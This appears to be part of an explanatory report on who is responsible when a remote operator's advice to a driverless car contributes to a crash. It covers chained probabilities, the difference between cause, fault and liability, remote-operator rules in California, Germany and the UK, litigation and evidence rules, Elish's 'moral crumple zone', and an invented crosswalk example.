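An uncertain timeline entry makes every later answer that relies on it uncertain. Suppose the investigator of the stop-arm case is 90% sure that the operator's reply controlled the car, 70% sure that the arm appeared in time, 80% sure that a competent operator would then have answered differently, and 90% sure that the car would have waited. If each figure assumes that the earlier answers were "yes", the chance that all four are true is:

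0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

The whole case against the operator is less than 50% likely, even though each step is more likely than not. If investigators then find a network log that raises the second figure from 70% to 95%, the probability of the whole case rises to 62%. That single record about video delay makes the case more likely than not, without adding any evidence about the operator's conduct.

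Courts don't multiply the probabilities this way. US judges usually tell juries to decide whether each element of a claim is more likely than not, so a jury could find against the operator even if the combined probability is only 45%. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew attention to this problem in 1977, and legal scholars still disagree about whether it is a flaw. An investigator's report can avoid the problem by stating the confidence in the whole chain as well as in each step. The percentages are judgments, so the report should also explain what they are based on.

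### Cause, fault and liability

Causing an event, being at fault for it and being legally liable are separate conclusions. An operator who approves a maneuver based on a frozen picture helps cause the resulting crash but is not at fault. An operator who clicks "yes" without looking is at fault, but has caused nothing if the software discards the answer. A company can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did everything right.

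An event can also have several causes. Smith worries that the Cruise crash has been reduced to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian," which leaves out the human driver who hit the woman first and fled. A court can hold both that driver and Cruise responsible and divide the damages between them.

### Asking the same of everyone else

The designers of the question and the display had months to think about them, while the operator had seconds to answer. Investigators can test the wording by showing the same session to two groups of operators, one with the original question and one with a clearer version. If 6 out of 20 answer the original wrongly and 1 out of 20 the clearer version, the wording is a plausible cause, although with groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. It would also count against the designers if earlier sessions had produced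 the same mistake and nobody had changed the question.

The employer chose how many operators were on shift, how long they worked and how quickly they had to answer. Its responsibility does not depend on the operator's. An operator with three waiting requests may have done as well as anyone could, and the employer may still have been careless in giving her three. If she handled a type of request the company had never certified her to handle, the company would be in breach of the California rules, and California courts can presume negligence from the breach of a safety regulation.

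An ADS can't be at fault in the way a person can, so the question is whether the engineers who decided how much weight to give a remote operator's reply were at fault. Judging their decision requires knowing what the sensors had detected when the reply arrived and whether the software checked the reply against it. The onboard recording is the right evidence for this because the software had access to the full sensor data.

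Some management decisions fall outside the timeline of a session. According to Koopman, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Even if the NTSB finds that the agent's "No" caused the violation of January 12, the decision to keep the cars running at 7:55 on a school morning will still be part of the explanation.

A company that deletes the only recording of an operator's screen may make it impossible to establish who was responsible for a crash, even though the deletion didn't cause it. The investigator should find out whether the company deleted the recording on a routine schedule, and whether anyone there already knew about the incident.

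### Who is driving when an assistant answers

The companies argue that a remote assistant gives advice and that the ADS remains the driver. The ADS has live data from every sensor, while the operator has delayed video, so the ADS is better placed to make the final decision. The companies also say their software can refuse bad advice. Zoox told Senator Markey that its car "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the operator's picture was out of date.

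The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues more broadly that remote assistants may have to make driving decisions, whatever the companies call them. For example, they may have to decide whether an object is a person, whether the car may enter the oncoming lane, or whether it is safe to move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. He writes that in January 2024 a Waymo car entered a junction on a red light because a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported.

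Koopman also imagines a case in which the Cruise car waits for instructions after hitting the pedestrian, and an operator tells it to pull over and then ignores signs that it is dragging her. He suggests that few people would hold that operator completely blameless. The example is useful because it keeps the car's movement the same and changes only who approved it.

A reader commenting on Koopman's article has a good reply for the industry. The reader argues that even if an operator tells a car that a path is clear, the car should still brake for anything it detects there. On this view, the operator can relax the car's ordinary driving rules but not its basic collision avoidance. This works well for a pedestrian in plain view of the sensors. It works less well for the color of a traffic light or the lights on a bus, because the software requested help after failing to resolve the question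 itself, so it has little to check the answer against. The operator shares the decision when the sensors can't settle the question, but the company's claim that the ADS is in charge is much stronger when they clearly detect a hazard.

Koopman doesn't object to treating the ADS as the driver, provided that the manufacturer answers for its driving. He would hold the manufacturer responsible even when an assistant gave bad advice, because the computer should not have accepted it. But he complains that companies can use the label to escape claims over both their assistants and their software. Yoshida explains in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* that if assistants have no safety role, an injured person will struggle to sue over an assistant's carelessness and has to prove that the software was defective, which is slower and more expensive. There may be no defect that the person can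 prove. A company could answer most of this objection by accepting responsibility for both its software and its assistants, while still treating the ADS as the driver.

### How the law allocates duties

Legislators have mostly avoided deciding how much responsibility a remote assistant shares. They usually make a company responsible for the vehicle and impose some conditions on the assistant.

| Jurisdiction | Who is answerable when the ADS is driving | Rules for the remote operator | Who compensates an injured person |
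|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations | Training, certification and a driver's license; remote drivers also need a personal permit | Whoever the injured person can prove liable |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, with separate duties for the technical supervisor | May approve a maneuver only if the data allow an assessment and traffic safety is not at risk | The keeper, without proof of fault, up to a cap |
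| United Kingdom | The company that obtained the vehicle's authorization, and the licensed operator | Duties fall mainly on the licensed company | The vehicle's insurer, which can then recover from others |

California's new rules date from April 28, 2026, and the California State Assembly (2026) describes them as the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. They set separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department changed both definitions to match SAE J3016 after industry comments. An earlier draft would have required a personal permit for assistants too, but the department had dropped this requirement by the January 2026 version of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (California DMV, 2026). The adopted rules require assistants to have a valid driver's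 license, but not specifically a US one. Remote drivers must also have been licensed for three years and have a fairly clean record.

These rules were written for testing, but California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services. Investigators can use the records that a company must keep of which requests each assistant is certified to handle. The company's safety case must also describe the data that assistants receive and give the average and maximum delays, which investigators can compare with the delay in a particular session.

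Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, and Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that notices may also go to operators, but the DMV's definition mentions only the manufacturer. The definition covers violations in autonomous mode, so a notice may not apply if a remote driver was steering. A log of who had control at each moment could therefore determine whether police should deal with a company or a person.

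The California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* is more open to interpretation. When nobody is in the driver's seat, it defines the operator as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A remote assistant who answers a question probably isn't that person, because the ADS is already engaged, but someone who remotely restarts the ADS after it has shut down might be.

A 2017 Texas statute instead treats the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator, solely for judging compliance with traffic law. Koopman reports that Oklahoma holds the ADS itself responsible for traffic violations, and he argues that if a careless assistant working abroad caused a death in Oklahoma, nobody would be responsible. That probably goes too far for civil claims, since the family could still sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but it is more plausible for criminal liability.

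Germany's Road Traffic Act has the most detailed rules for remote operators, whom it calls technical supervisors. The vehicle must give the supervisor data for assessing the situation, and the supervisor must approve a proposed maneuver only when those data make an assessment possible and the maneuver does not endanger traffic. A supervisor who approves a maneuver while viewing a recognizably frozen picture may therefore have broken a duty. The act also requires the vehicle to refuse a supervisor's maneuver that would endanger people, so what the US companies offer as an assurance is a legal requirement in Germany. The vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to €10 million in total per accident, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. A victim can therefore usually collect from the keeper's insurer without proving what the supervisor's screen showed.

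In the UK, a licensed operator will have to detect and deal with problems during a journey, and regulators will be able to fine the company or withdraw its license. In 2023, the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, advised the government on remote driving. It proposed a separate license for companies that drive vehicles remotely, and recommended that remote drivers not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad until international agreements make it possible to enforce the law there.

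### Suing the operator, the employer or the manufacturer

An injured person in the US who sues for negligence has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Few would sue the operator alone, because operators rarely have enough money to pay. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for the negligence of employees at work. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the interviewee Gallun says that courts would traditionally treat an employee who drives remotely like any other driver, which makes the employer liable. Gallun adds that statutes naming the ADS as the driver leave the legal status of remote assistance unclear.

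Companies are generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor's staff, but there are exceptions, especially when the company controls how the staff do their work. Waymo certifies even the agents who work for its vendors in the Philippines, and it supplies the software that chooses the questions they are asked, so a plaintiff could fairly argue that it controls their work. An employer can also be negligent itself, by training operators poorly or hiring too few of them. In that case, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the operator did anything wrong.

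In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to show a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. According to Mondaq's *Autonomous Vehicles Driverless Does Not Mean Liability-Less*, courts are likely to use these traditional rules while there is no federal liability standard for autonomous vehicles. Showing the remote operator a misleading question, or a frozen picture without a warning, could count as a design defect. Some lawyers would prefer to judge the driving itself. A workshop summary, University of Zurich's *Autonomous Driving and the Legal Challenges of Allocating Liability* (2026), mentions a proposed "reasonable computer driver" standard, under which a court would presumably compare the vehicle's behavior with a careful driver's. The plaintiff would then have less need to find the fault in the software.

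### Using a timeline in court

In a US trial, an expert witness usually presents the timeline and has to explain how they aligned the clocks and estimated the video delay. Federal judges must be satisfied that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably, so an unexplained correction of 0.4 s could lead a judge to exclude one side's main witness. Session logs can usually be admitted as business records. A lawyer who offers a replay of the operator's screen as evidence of what the operator saw must prove that the replay is accurate. Less proof is needed if the replay only illustrates testimony, but then it isn't evidence.

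Changes a company makes after a crash have limited use as evidence in court. If the company rewrites its question a week later, federal rules bar a plaintiff from using the rewrite to prove negligence or a defect, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. A plaintiff may still use it to show that a better question was feasible, if the company disputes that. California state courts also admit such evidence in strict product liability cases.

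A timeline that is sufficient proof in one forum may not be in another. Civil courts in the US and the UK ask whether a claim is more likely than not. To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. German civil judges have to be convinced that a fact is true, which is more demanding than finding it probable. The NTSB names a probable cause without applying any of these tests, and it can name several contributing factors without dividing the blame among them.

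Plaintiffs can't rely on the NTSB's conclusions to prove their case, because federal law bars its reports from use as evidence in civil suits for damages. In its regulations, the NTSB interprets the bar as applying to reports that contain the Board's conclusions, and allows courts to admit its investigators' factual reports. In a suit over a crash like Austin's, a factual report on the operator's session might therefore be admissible, but the Board's finding of probable cause would not be. NTSB employees can testify about facts but not give opinions, and only in depositions or in writing rather than in court, so lawyers need their own expert to explain what the facts mean.

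When electronic records are missing, a federal court first asks whether the company had a duty to keep them, which normally begins once it could reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company then failed to take reasonable steps to keep a record, and nothing can replace it, the court can order measures to offset the harm to the other side. The court may tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavorable only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of it; carelessness isn't enough. State courts have their own rules, some of them looser. A recording that the system never made doesn't count as lost evidence, though a plaintiff can argue that a competent designer would have had the system make one. Koopman wants states to require an auditable log of who took part in each remote interaction.

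### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control room light went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, yet much of the blame still fell on them.

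Remote operators fit the description. Software selects the question they answer, a network degrades the picture they see, and their employer decides how long they have to respond. They may be the only people whose names appear in the session log. After the Tempe crash, the test car's operator pleaded guilty, while Uber was not criminally charged. In the Austin case, a headline gave human error as the cause before the NTSB had named one. A company that holds the records could encourage people to blame the operator by publishing the operator's reply but withholding the picture on the operator's screen.

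The Cruise crash fits Elish's idea less well. The authorities punished the company, executives lost their jobs, and nobody has publicly named the operators. The idea is best treated as a warning about how investigations can go wrong, and the facts of each case may or may not bear it out. The four questions test it directly. If the operator could not have prevented the injury, or the screen never showed the hazard, blaming the operator would be an example of what Elish describes.

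But the phrase can also excuse a careless operator who clicks "yes" without looking. An investigator can check for this by comparing the operator's reply times with those of colleagues who handled the same type of request. If most take six seconds and this operator regularly takes one, a quick reply during the incident looks like a habit. If the employer encouraged that habit by setting a target for quick answers, it shares the blame.

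Excusing a careless operator can also hurt the victim. An employer is liable under *respondeat superior* only if the employee was negligent, so finding that the operator was not negligent removes the simplest claim against the company. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) proposes a reasonable middle position. If a human driver would have been accountable for the same conduct, the remote assistant and the employer should be too, but only to the degree that they avoidably contributed to the harm.

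### One incident, two timelines

In a final invented example, a driverless taxi waits at night at a crosswalk where steam is rising from a manhole. The software can't determine whether anyone is in the steam, so it sends an operator the question "Is the crosswalk clear?" A man with a cane steps off the curb at 0 s. The operator clicks "Yes" at 3.0 s, and the software then treats the shape in the steam as harmless. The car sets off at 3.4 s and hits the man at 6.0 s at about 6 mph, breaking his hip.

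The session log is the same in both timelines. In one, the video was live, with a delay of 0.3 to 0.5 s. In the other, the picture froze before the man stepped out and did not recover until 4.0 s, and the software displayed no warning.

| Question | Live picture | Frozen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Could the operator permit the movement? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the man on the screen in time? | Yes, for 2.5 to 2.7 s before the click | No, he first appeared 1.0 s after it |
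| Would a competent operator have answered differently? | Probably; in a replay test, 17 of 20 said "No" | No; all 20 said "Yes" |
| Would a different action have prevented the injury? | Yes, the car waits if the answer is "No" | Possibly, if the operator had stopped the car after 4.0 s |

If the operator saw a live picture, there is a good case that she was negligent, especially if she had no other requests waiting. The case isn't overwhelming, since 3 of the 20 made the same mistake. Her employer would probably be liable for her error, and the software's designers would still have to explain why one word was enough to make the car disregard a moving shape in a crosswalk.

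If the picture was frozen, the operator's "Yes" helped cause the injury, but she was not at fault for giving it. She might still be at fault if she should have stopped the car once the man appeared. If the car gained speed at 1 m/s² and could brake at 3 m/s², a stop command had to reach it by about 5.65 s to save him. An operator who took one to two seconds to react would have got the command there between 5.1 and 6.1 s, including 0.1 s for it to travel. Only a quick reaction would therefore have saved him, assuming she was still connected. The stronger claim is against whoever designed a display that could freeze without warning and software that accepted an answer based on an old picture. A simple safeguard would have been to attach the capture time of the last displayed frame to each reply, so that the car could reject replies based on a frame more than a second old.

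If the company had deleted the network log and kept no recording of the screen, nobody could tell which timeline was correct, so a finding that the operator was careless would be a guess. The finding about the software would still hold, because in both timelines the car's sensors had detected the man before the car moved.

A court willing to presume that the missing log was unfavorable to the company would still have to decide what "unfavorable" meant. A log showing a clear live picture would support a negligence claim, while one showing a freeze would support a product liability claim. The injured man can plead both claims as alternatives. If one company built the car and employed the operator, he may be able to recover from it either way, but if a contractor employed her, what the missing log showed could determine which company has to pay.
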